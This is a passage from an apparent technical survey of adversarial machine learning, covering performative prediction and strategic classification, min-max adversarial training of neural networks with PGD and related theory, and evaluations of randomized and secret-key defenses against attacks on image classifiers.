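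To see why, let $G(\theta)$ be the model that results from retraining on $D(\theta)$, and compare two starting models $\theta$ and $\theta'$. If nothing limits the parameters, the gradient of the expected loss on $D(\theta')$ is zero at $G(\theta')$. Replacing $D(\theta')$ with $D(\theta)$ moves the data by at most $s\|\theta-\theta'\|$, so it changes this gradient by at most $\beta s\|\theta-\theta'\|$. Because the loss curves upward by at least $\gamma$, the new minimum $G(\theta)$ cannot be far away:

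$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\;\le\;\frac{s\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If $\theta'$ is the stable model, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most $s\beta/\gamma$. In the spam game β and γ are both 1, so this factor equals $s$, which is 1 in the version that alternates and 1/2 in the version that converges. Retraining always converges when $s$ is below $\gamma/\beta$, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that it can fail as soon as $s$ reaches that value. They also show that every stable model lies within $2Ls/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

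One experiment tested repeated retraining on credit records of 18,357 people, about 45 percent of whom had defaulted. Simulated applicants could change three of the ten features: how much of their credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. A fully retrained logistic regression model converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. When the defender instead took a single gradient step per round, the model still converged when applicants responded weakly, even though none of the settings met the theoretical condition for convergence with that method.

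Better algorithms may not help much in finding a stable model once people react strongly to it. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when $s\beta/\gamma$ is only slightly above 1, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game. This holds even for squared losses and data that shift linearly with the model.

A stable mixture of models is easier to find. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes Farina and Perdomo's result on learning algorithms whose average regret shrinks to zero. If the defender picks at random among all the models such an algorithm has deployed, the mixture is approximately stable, however people react.

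An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows why randomizing can help. The defender predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. No single prediction is stable. But if the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between 1/2 and a number just below it, both outcomes are equally common, and no fixed prediction does noticeably better on those outcomes than the coin toss.

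### Whoever updates more slowly leads

All these models assume that people react fully to each new rule before the defender changes it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, dropped this assumption. Suppose spammers rewrite their messages once a week, but the filter retrains every few hours. A spammer who picks the best message against today's filter will face a different filter for most of the week. The spammer does better by picking a message that will work well after the filter has adapted to it, which makes the spammer the leader. If the filter stays in place for months, the spammers can adapt to it fully and the defender leads.

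Zrnic and colleagues prove that play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower player leads, if the difference in speed is large enough, both players learn competently and the losses are well behaved. A platform that can retrain quickly can therefore choose the order of moves. Zrnic and colleagues give the example of ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then came back.

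In some cases both sides prefer the agents to move first. In one example, the defender predicts an outcome from a single feature that equals it and has mean 0 and variance 1. Each agent wants a high prediction and can raise their feature by up to 2. If they all raise it by $m$, the defender's best weight is $1/(1+m^2)$, and the average prediction rises by $m/(1+m^2)$.

| Who leads | Shift $m$ | Defender's weight | Agents' gain | Defender's loss |
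|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 2 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Agents | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

When the defender leads, the weight is already fixed and the agents exaggerate as much as possible. When the agents lead, they hold back because they know more exaggeration would make the defender trust the feature less. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues' spammer left some telltale marks in place for the same reason.

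Two features of the example limit how far it applies to real applicants. First, the agents act as one player, whereas a single applicant has too little influence on retraining to gain from holding back, which is why the drivers had to coordinate. Second, the prediction has no constant term. If it had one, the defender could subtract the common shift, and the order of moves would make no difference.

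Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, in a setting where only people with negative labels change their features, so subtracting a common shift would not undo the change. Neither side does worse at the equilibrium where people lead than at the one where the classifier leads. In simulations with 100 data points, when people could shift their features by up to 2 and 10 or 50 percent had positive labels, both sides did clearly better with people leading. The order made no difference in the long run when 90 percent had positive labels or the largest shift was 1.

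### Hiding the rule

Even if a bank keeps its cutoff secret to prevent gaming, applicants can learn about it from friends and websites. In Germany, volunteers collected people's data to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit agency SCHUFA. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when applicants respond to a guess $\hat f$ instead of the true rule $f$. They define the *price of opacity* as the error rate when applicants respond to $\hat f$ minus the error rate when applicants respond to $f$.

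Suppose the bank sets its cutoff at 72, expecting good applicants to raise their scores to meet it, but doesn't tell them the cutoff. If they believe it is 71.9, those who start between 70 and 71.9 raise their scores only to 71.9, and those who start just above 71.9 don't move. The bank then rejects every good applicant who started between 70 and 72, although their guess was off by only a tenth of a point. If they believe the cutoff is 73, those who start between 70 and 71 think it is out of reach and don't try.

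Secrecy can also help, when applicants' mistakes happen to cancel the bank's. But it can only correct decisions that the bank would have got wrong under an open policy, so the share of people whose decisions it corrects cannot exceed the open policy's error rate. If secrecy changes the decision for a share of people more than twice that error rate, it must cause more errors than it corrects.

Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of keeping the rule secret, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Simulated applicants either knew the rule or inferred it from a sample of past decisions. When they knew it, Hardt and colleagues' method was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on unaltered data, which reached 84 percent. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when samples were small, and by about 4 points even when applicants had seen 4,096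 decisions. With small samples, the lender rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted under an open policy. People with few connections on the site's social network were at a particular disadvantage. One simulated applicant qualified without any changes, but because nearly all her contacts had been denied loans, she changed her application and was turned down.

These losses arise because the lender prepares for applicants who know the rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender who could predict applicants' guesses about the rule could again learn a nearly optimal one, but keeping the rule secret makes those guesses harder to predict.

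Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied applicants who see only past rules, as when universities publish last year's cutoffs. The applicants respond to a weighted average of these rules, in which each rule counts $r$ times as much as the next newer one. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the defender's mistakes by $1/(1-r)$, or by the largest number of original feature sets from which applicants can reach the same altered features. With $r=0.9$, the first factor is 10. Misinformed applicants may change their features even when no change can help them, and the defender, who sees only the altered features, then cannot tell what the original ones were. The bounds apply to deterministic learning methods and assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly if applicants knew it.

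### Publishing a lottery

The defender can instead publish the probability of acceptance for every set of features and keep only the outcome of the random draw secret. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example where this improves accuracy. Half the applicants are at level 1 and unqualified, and the other half are at level 2 and qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and moving up takes effort equivalent to 0.5. The defender cannot require more than level 2 because no higher level exists. Any deterministic rule ends up accepting everyone or no one and is right half the time. If the defender always accepts level 2 and accepts level 1 half the time, moving up gains an applicant only 0.5, which doesn't justify the effort. Everyone therefore stays at their original level, and the defender is right 75 percent of the time.

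Braverman and Garg also count the effort that gaming forces on qualified applicants. They define a rule's *efficiency* as its accuracy minus this effort, and prove that for a broad class of costs on a single feature, some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to move. Its acceptance probability never rises by more than the cost of the move:

$$f(x')-f(x)\;\le\;c(x,x').$$

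In the bank example, the probability of approval can rise by 0.5 per point, from 0 at a score of 69 to 1 at 71. Suppose there are 100 applicants for every point of score. The fixed cutoff of 72 makes no errors, but good applicants between 70 and 72 spend as much in total as 100 loans are worth to them. With the lottery, the bank makes 50 wrong decisions on average and applicants spend nothing.

But the bank has to commit to the lottery. Once applicants have left their scores unchanged, it can see their true scores and would do better to accept exactly those above 70. Braverman and Garg prove that any randomized rule more accurate than every deterministic one has this weakness. The temptation to abandon the lottery is greater when many universities or lenders compete, because each has little effect on how applicants behave overall. The law may also forbid treating applicants with identical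 records differently.

Noisy information can have a similar effect without a lottery. Braverman and Garg construct cases where a fixed cutoff on a noisy score is more accurate than any fixed cutoff on the exact score, because applicants can no longer guarantee acceptance by making a small change. They suggest that limiting what the decision-maker sees may be easier to enforce than a promise to ignore information it already has.

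## 2017–2026: Min-max training of neural networks

A loan applicant alters a record only if the loan is worth the effort. Image classifiers are usually tested against an attacker who ignores effort and will make any alteration in the perturbation set that causes an error. Researchers had studied such worst-case attackers for simple classifiers well before they turned to neural networks.

In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) assumed that the defender knows only the mean and covariance of each class, and looked for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over all distributions with those values. For a linear classifier, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives the worst case exactly. If the average score of a class lies $k$ standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary, the error on that class can be as high as $1/(1+k^2)$.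 At $k=3$ that is 10 percent, whereas the error would be only about 0.1 percent if the scores followed a bell curve. In a talk the same year, *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, El Ghaoui connected such classifiers to robust optimization, which looks for decisions that still work under the worst values of uncertain data.

In that game the opponent picks a whole distribution. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) instead lets the opponent delete features at test time, such as words from an email or pixels from a handwritten digit. Against a linear classifier, the most damaging deletion of $K$ features removes the $K$ that contribute most to the correct answer. Globerson and Roweis showed how to use quadratic programming, a standard type of optimization, to find the classifier that best withstands such deletions.

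### The exact worst case for a linear classifier

Now suppose the attacker can change every feature a little, by at most ε each. This is a ball of radius ε in the *max norm*, which measures a change by its largest entry. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 and let the classifier output the sign of $w^\top x$. The margin $y\,w^\top x$ is positive when the classifier is right. A perturbation $\delta$ adds $y\,w_i\delta_i$ to the margin for each feature $i$, and the lowest possible value of that term is $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, which the attacker gets by choosing $\delta_i=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Adding up the features gives

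$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\,y\,w^\top(x+\delta)\;=\;y\,w^\top x-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\;=\;y\,w^\top x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

With weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, every margin falls by 0.35. The attack depends on the label and the weights but not on the input.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, built a data set that shows that many small weights can add up to a large loss. Its first feature equals the label 70 percent of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Another 2,000 features each average 0.01 for positive examples and −0.01 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.02.

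A classifier that gives weight 1 to each of the 2,000 weak features and ignores the first has an average margin of 20, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. It is almost never wrong on unaltered data. But the attacker can subtract 0.02 × 2,000 = 40 from every margin, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 70 percent of the time, and the attacker can only cut its margin from 1 to 0.98.

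Since the worst case has a formula, the defender can put it into the training loss. With the usual SVM loss, the defender minimizes the average of $\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)$. This is an ordinary convex minimization, with no maximization over attacks left to solve.

### The objective and the training loop

No such formula exists for a neural network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore kept both levels and searched for the worst input numerically. Their objective is

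$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $S$ for the allowed changes. The loss $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Apart from this smooth loss in place of a count of errors, the objective is the adversarial risk.

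The attacker therefore moves second on every input and can tailor $\delta$ to each image. If the maximum were outside the average, the attacker would have to find a single change that works on all images, and would generally do less damage. The defender gets a guarantee in return, because no allowed change to an image will fool the network if the worst-case loss on that image is small enough.

*Adversarial training* tries to solve this problem by repeating four steps:

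1. Draw a small batch of training images.
2. Attack each one. Start at a random point of its perturbation set, move every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, return to the perturbation set if the step has left it, and repeat several times.
3. Treat the altered images as fixed, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

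The attack in the second step is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). With $\Pi$ for the return to the perturbation set, each of its moves is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and ran PGD for seven steps of size 2. A single step of size ε finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier, but a network's loss has many peaks, and PGD may stop at a low one.

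Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The loss peaks it found lay far apart, but their heights were nearly the same. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence covers only the networks they examined, and they acknowledged that a much higher, isolated peak could still exist.

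### Why the gradient at the worst input is the right one

The third step looks questionable, because the attacker would pick different images if the weights changed. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, answers this concern. Let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss on one image, let $\phi(\theta)=\max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$, and let $\delta^*$ be the worst change at the current weights. If $\delta^*$ is the only worst change and $g$ is smooth in the weights, then

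$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\,g(\theta,\delta^*).$$

To see why, consider any other weights $\theta'$. The attacker could still use $\delta^*$ against them, so $\phi(\theta')\ge g(\theta',\delta^*)$, with equality at $\theta'=\theta$. The difference $\phi(\theta')-g(\theta',\delta^*)$ is therefore smallest at $\theta'=\theta$, so its gradient there is zero, and $\phi$ and $g(\cdot,\delta^*)$ have the same gradient at $\theta$. The attacker's adjustment to a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on $\phi$.

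This holds for the linear classifier. If the defender holds the worst perturbation $\delta$ fixed, it contributes $-y\,\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ to the gradient of $-y\,w^\top(x+\delta)$ with respect to $w$. Differentiating the exact penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ gives the same vector, as long as no weight is zero.

Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary for cases where several changes tie for worst. It says that the defender may pick any one of them, and that a step against its gradient will lower the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is wrong. A lecture by Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, gives a one-line counterexample:

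$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{-1\le\delta\le1}\theta\,\delta=|\theta|.$$

At $\theta=0$, every $\delta$ gives the same loss. A defender who picks $\delta=1$ finds a gradient of 1 and lowers $\theta$, but this raises the worst-case loss, $|\theta|$. The worst-case loss does rise in the direction of the gradient, as the faulty proof establishes, but the proof is wrong to conclude that it must fall in the opposite direction, because it can rise in both directions when several values of $\delta$ tie.

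The error seems to do little harm in practice. Latorre and colleagues devised a method that looks for a true direction of descent, and networks trained with it on CIFAR-10 gained robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with the standard ReLU units and batch normalization. The researchers say that current theory cannot explain this.

### What a weak attack does to training

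A failed search for the worst input is more serious than a tie. Suppose an input has a margin of 1.5 under the SVM loss, which is zero for margins of 1 or more. The worst perturbation would lower the margin to 0.5 and make the loss positive, but a weak search lowers it only to 1.1. The loss and its gradient are then both zero, so the defender learns nothing from that input. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that in networks, too, a poor solution to the inner problem can produce a zero direction, so that training cannot proceed.

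Training against a weak attack can also leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network in three ways and measured its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

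The network in the middle row did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones. The one-step attack makes such a narrow range of changes that the network learned to recognize them, but it had no resistance to an attacker who searched further. The objective calls for weights that withstand the attacker's best reply, and the defender had only found a good reply to one procedure.

The size of the network also affects the result. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks learned to give every image the same label, although networks of the same size were reasonably accurate after ordinary training. The value of the game depends on which classifiers the defender can choose from, and a small network may be unable to represent any classifier that stays accurate under attack.

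### Robustness then and now

The 45.8 percent in the table was the main CIFAR-10 result of 2017. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the corresponding network labeled 98.8 percent of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3 percent under the strongest attack tried, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks were weaker when the attacker lacked access to the network. Seven-step PGD reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50.0 percent when it used the network's own gradients, but only to 64.2 percent when it used those of an independently trained copy.

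RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now tests CIFAR-10 defenses with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of four attacks, allowing changes of up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of the pixel range. The network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 44.04 percent of the attacked images correctly and ranks 79th. The top entry, a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues that trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, scores 73.71 percent under attack and 93.68 percent on unaltered images. The attacker therefore still defeats the best listed defense on more than a quarter of the images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best listed score under attack is 42.66 percent.

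AutoAttack, a standard test, computes its images after seeing the network, but its designers settled the procedure years ago, so a later defender can build a defense that it handles badly. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, therefore invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. One such attack lowered the score of the entry now in second place, which adds a component to the top network. That entry scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, enough for first place, but 73.10 percent under the modified attack.

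### Taking turns can miss the robust classifier

Adversarial training looks like a game in which the players take turns, but taking turns can keep the defender from settling on a good classifier. Balcan and colleagues studied a linear defender who fully retrains after each attack. One of the 2,000 weak features in their data averages 0.01 for positive examples, so the defender gives it a positive weight. The attacker subtracts 0.02, which makes the average −0.01, and the defender retrains on the altered data and makes the weight negative. The attacker then adds 0.02 to the original feature, which makes the average 0.03, and the defender's weight turns positive again.

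Balcan and colleagues prove that a feature's weight never keeps its sign from one round to the next if the feature's average is at most ε. They assume that the features are independent given the label and that each feature's averages for the two classes are equal in size and opposite in sign. With enough weak features and a large enough penalty on the weights, training never converges. In their experiment, the defender who took turns with the attacker labeled all unaltered inputs correctly but no attacked ones. A defender who minimized the exact worst-case loss labeled 70 percent correctly in both cases.

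The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, although other versions of the contest have none. At this equilibrium the attacker shifts each weak feature by only 0.01, less than its full budget, so that these features average zero for both classes and carry no information about the label. The defender then gives them zero weight, and the attacker gains nothing by shifting them differently. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all features the attacker can reverse. If the players take turns and the attacker always uses its full budget, the defender never reaches this classifier, because a feature pushed past zero becomes useful again with the opposite sign.

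This result is a weaker objection to the training loop of Mądry and colleagues than it first appears. In that loop, the defender takes one small step after each attack, and then the attacker attacks again. By Danskin's theorem, that step follows the gradient of the worst-case loss, so it already allows for the attacker's reply. An experiment by Balcan and colleagues supports this reading. They trained linear classifiers to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, against attacks that could change the images by up to 64/255. When the defender took a single gradient step per attack, to their surprise, alternating between attacker and defender gave about the same robust accuracy as minimizing the exact worst-case loss. With more steps, the defender optimized too thoroughly against an attack that was already out of date, and robust accuracy fell by 10 percent with two steps and by almost 20 percent with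 three.

Large networks do show a related problem, called *robust overfitting*. Accuracy under attack on new images peaks partway through training, soon after the defender starts taking smaller steps, and then declines. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes the decline to an imbalance between the players after this change, when the network memorizes features of the training images that do not hold up against attacks on new ones. It also notes that earlier equilibrium results cover only toy models, such as linear classifiers, and players that do not change over time.

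### A loss that misleads the attacker

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, attribute robust overfitting to the loss function. The defender wants few errors, but the error count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training uses cross-entropy instead. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is never below the error count, so making it small also makes errors rare. The same substitution does not work for the attacker, who can raise this upper bound without causing an error.

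An example from Cevher's lecture has four classes, the first of which is correct. The attacker can choose between two altered images, and the network gives these probabilities:

| Altered image | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Cross-entropy | Network's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.35 | Correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximizes the cross-entropy submits image A, which the classifier labels correctly, although it would have misclassified image B. The defender then trains on A instead of B.

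Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different goal. Let $f_\theta(x)_j$ be the network's score for class $j$. The attacker maximizes the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one, while the defender still minimizes a smooth loss $\ell$ such as the cross-entropy:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\,\max_{j\ne y}\,\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big].$$

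The attack succeeds if the largest lead is positive, and no allowed change can fool the network if it is negative. The method, called BETA, runs one attack toward each wrong class and keeps the best, so it needs nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10.

This is a bilevel program like the one Brückner and Scheffer wrote for spam, and the players again have different objectives, but for a different reason. Brückner and Scheffer thought that real senders do not want to harm the defender as such. Robey and colleagues still have a zero-sum contest over errors in mind, and separate the objectives only so that each player's algorithm serves that player's true aim. The drawback is that Danskin's theorem no longer justifies treating the attacked image as fixed, because $\delta^*$ now maximizes the lead and not the defender's loss.

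In CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained with ten-step PGD peaked at 46.7 percent accuracy against a similar attack, then fell to 39.9 percent by the end of training. With BETA, accuracy fell only from 45.7 to 45.4 percent. But a defender can also avoid the decline by keeping the best version of the network, and the best versions were about equally robust against a stronger attack, with 44.4 percent accuracy for PGD and 44.3 percent for BETA. The experiment also doesn't settle what causes robust overfitting, because BETA strengthens the attacker during training, which might also correct an imbalance between the players.

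When used to evaluate trained networks, BETA came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading models. One of AutoAttack's attacks, which also targets particular wrong classes, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. The leaderboard's scores therefore do not depend on the misleading loss, even though many of the listed networks were trained with it.

With only two classes, the example above cannot arise, because the cross-entropy always rises as the wrong class's score increases relative to the right one's. The attacker's search can still stall, since the loss is almost flat where the network is confidently right. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora have the attacker maximize a mirror image of the loss instead. This reflected loss is steep in that region and never exceeds the error count. They prove that the attack then converges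 and, for linearly separable data, also bound the number of training steps needed for two-layer networks of any width.

### Whether real attackers play this game

All of this work takes the perturbation set as given. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether that set matches the limits on any real attacker. They found well over fifty papers with the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it by at most ε. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need a change that nobody can notice, and found no compelling example.

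Real attackers usually have more freedom. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Spammers who hide text in pictures draw the whole picture from scratch. Malware authors can rewrite their program in any way, as long as it still runs and does its damage. Spammers and malware authors can also choose their starting point, whereas in the usual objective it is picked at random.

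The most common example in these papers is a stop sign with subtle marks that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues note that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either attack requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. The car's designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because some blow over in the wind.

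Distance in pixels is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change. Mądry and colleagues called for better measures of similarity, and their objective allows any set $S$. But the second step of the training loop requires a set that an algorithm can search by following gradients, and the set of all programs that deliver a given piece of malware can't be searched this way.

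Robust training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and Gilmer and colleagues doubted that a stop-sign detector should accept that loss. By a rough calculation from the 2017 figures, if a share $q$ of images comes from an attacker using 20-step PGD, the ordinary network gets $95.2-91.7q$ percent right and the robust one $87.3-41.5q$ percent. The robust network is better only if $q$ exceeds about 16 percent. The threshold is about 1.5 percent when the top network on RobustBench is compared with the ordinary network listed there, although the top network is larger and had far more training data. Both calculations treat all errors as equally bad and assume that the attacker stays within the perturbation set.

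According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies that deploy malware classifiers often assume that a determined attacker can fool them. They use the classifiers against unsophisticated attackers with little to gain from evasion, or to send suspicious files to the right human experts.

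## 2018–2026: Hidden randomness and secret keys as defenses

Adversarial training aims for a network that withstands attack even if the attacker has a complete copy of it. A defender can also try to keep part of the system secret. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. A key is short, and it is easier to hide and replace than a whole design.

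*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to classifiers. It recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, and accepts a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it. A fixed list of random numbers added to every output would fail the second condition, because an attacker who can predict the normal output can subtract it from the observed one to recover the numbers.

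A defense can draw a new random value for each query and still be consistent with the principle, as long as the distribution is public. It can also draw a key once and keep it, if attackers cannot extract the key. Keeping the design itself secret violates the principle. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposes a secret design that uses obfuscated logic to hide how the system processes an image before the network receives it, and that refuses queries from anyone without a key. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing evaluation should at least let the attacker submit queries and know the architecture and the training algorithm.

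A fixed key can leak through the system's answers, but drawing new randomness for each query gives the attacker another chance every time.

### Attacking the average

Suppose the defense applies a random transformation $t$ to each image $x$ before the classifier $f$ labels it. The attacker, who knows only the distribution of $t$, looks for the altered image that does most damage on average. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from $m$ sample draws:

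$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\;=\;\mathbb E_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\nabla_x L(f(t_j(x)),y).$$

This technique is called *expectation over transformation*. At each step of an attack such as PGD, the attacker simulates several draws, averages their gradients and moves the image in the resulting direction. Some transformations have no useful gradient, for instance because they round pixel values. For these, the attacker uses the real transformation to compute the output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. If the transformation changes the image only slightly, an approximation that leaves the image unchanged is often good enough.

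Athalye and colleagues used these techniques against several randomized defenses from a 2018 machine learning conference. One defense resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers' strongest attack had reduced accuracy to 32.8 percent, and they had called an attack on the full range of random choices "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over those choices reduced accuracy to zero, even when it counted as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials. Another defense switched off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it only against an attack that took a single gradient step. Averaging ten random draws at each step also reduced its accuracy to zero.

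In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether attackers needed the averaging. They repeated attacks on five randomized defenses with one random draw per step instead of the original 10 to 1,000. At least 96 percent of the attacks still succeeded against every defense. Against random resizing, 200 gradient computations were enough, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. An attack with many small steps uses a new draw at each step, so it averages over the draws anyway.

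Averaging over several random draws at each step helped the attack when the defense added heavy noise to each image. An attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3 percent of images, compared with 34.8 percent for one with 1,000 steps and one draw per step.

### Robustness that comes from errors

Strong randomness also makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs. Defenders usually correct this by retraining on transformed data or by taking a majority vote over many draws. Gao and colleagues show that these corrections remove much of the protection.

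In their example, the classifier outputs the sign of a single feature, which averages 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The defense adds random noise that averages 1. The table shows the results when the noise also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift the feature by 0.5. The last column gives the share of correct decisions that remain correct under attack.

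| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct decisions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise added, classifier retrained | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Noise lowers accuracy under attack from 69 to 61 percent because it causes many errors before the attacker does anything. By the measure in the last column, however, it makes the classifier more robust. Retraining recovers some of the lost accuracy, and voting recovers the rest by restoring the original classifier along with its weaknesses. Researchers often report an attack's success rate only on inputs that the classifier originally got right, which can make a noisy defense look better than it is.

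Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off on real images with a defense that applies several random transformations in a row. Retraining on transformed images raised ordinary accuracy above 90 percent, but attacks then succeeded almost every time.

Randomness also hides nothing from an attacker who knows its distribution if the defender takes a vote or average over enough draws. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that the expected output of a randomized classifier is itself a deterministic classifier. The attacker can estimate that output as well as the defender can. The paper also criticizes the practice of counting an attack as successful after too few draws, because an image that fools the system on those draws may not fool the average.

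According to Gao and colleagues, random preprocessing can still hinder an attacker who can make only a few queries and knows little about the transformations. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes from a series of broken defenses that adding randomness rarely helps unless the defense has a principled reason for using it.

### Trying again until it works

Fresh randomness can even make a defense weaker. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs only one error. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier labels this input correctly on a single try. If the draws are independent, it gives the correct label $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. With $p=0.95$ and $N=50$,

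$$0.95^{50}\approx0.077,$$

so the attacker succeeds at least once with a probability of about 92 percent.

If the defender draws the random values once and keeps them, the chance of handling the input correctly is still 95 percent, but the fiftieth submission gets the same answer as the first. When each draw is correct with probability $p$, fresh draws handle all $N$ submissions correctly with probability $p^N\le p$. Fresh draws are therefore never better than a fixed one against pure repetition, and they are equally good only when $p$ is 0 or 1. For example, resubmitting the same input doesn't help an attacker against a classifier that is always right on 95 percent of inputs and always wrong on the others.

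Lucas and colleagues tested repeated attack attempts against *randomized smoothing*, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They compared the standard version, which draws fresh noise for every prediction, with one that reuses the same noise. After repeated attempts, the version with fresh noise was less accurate than the fixed one, even with 100 copies per vote, the number used in the original method.

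An attacker who knows a fixed draw of noise can tailor an image to it, so Lucas and colleagues also ran PGD attacks against fresh and fixed versions of three defenses. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once each vote used around five noisy copies of the image. Robustness was also nearly identical for the two versions of a defense that adds noise and then adjusts the image to look more like the training data.

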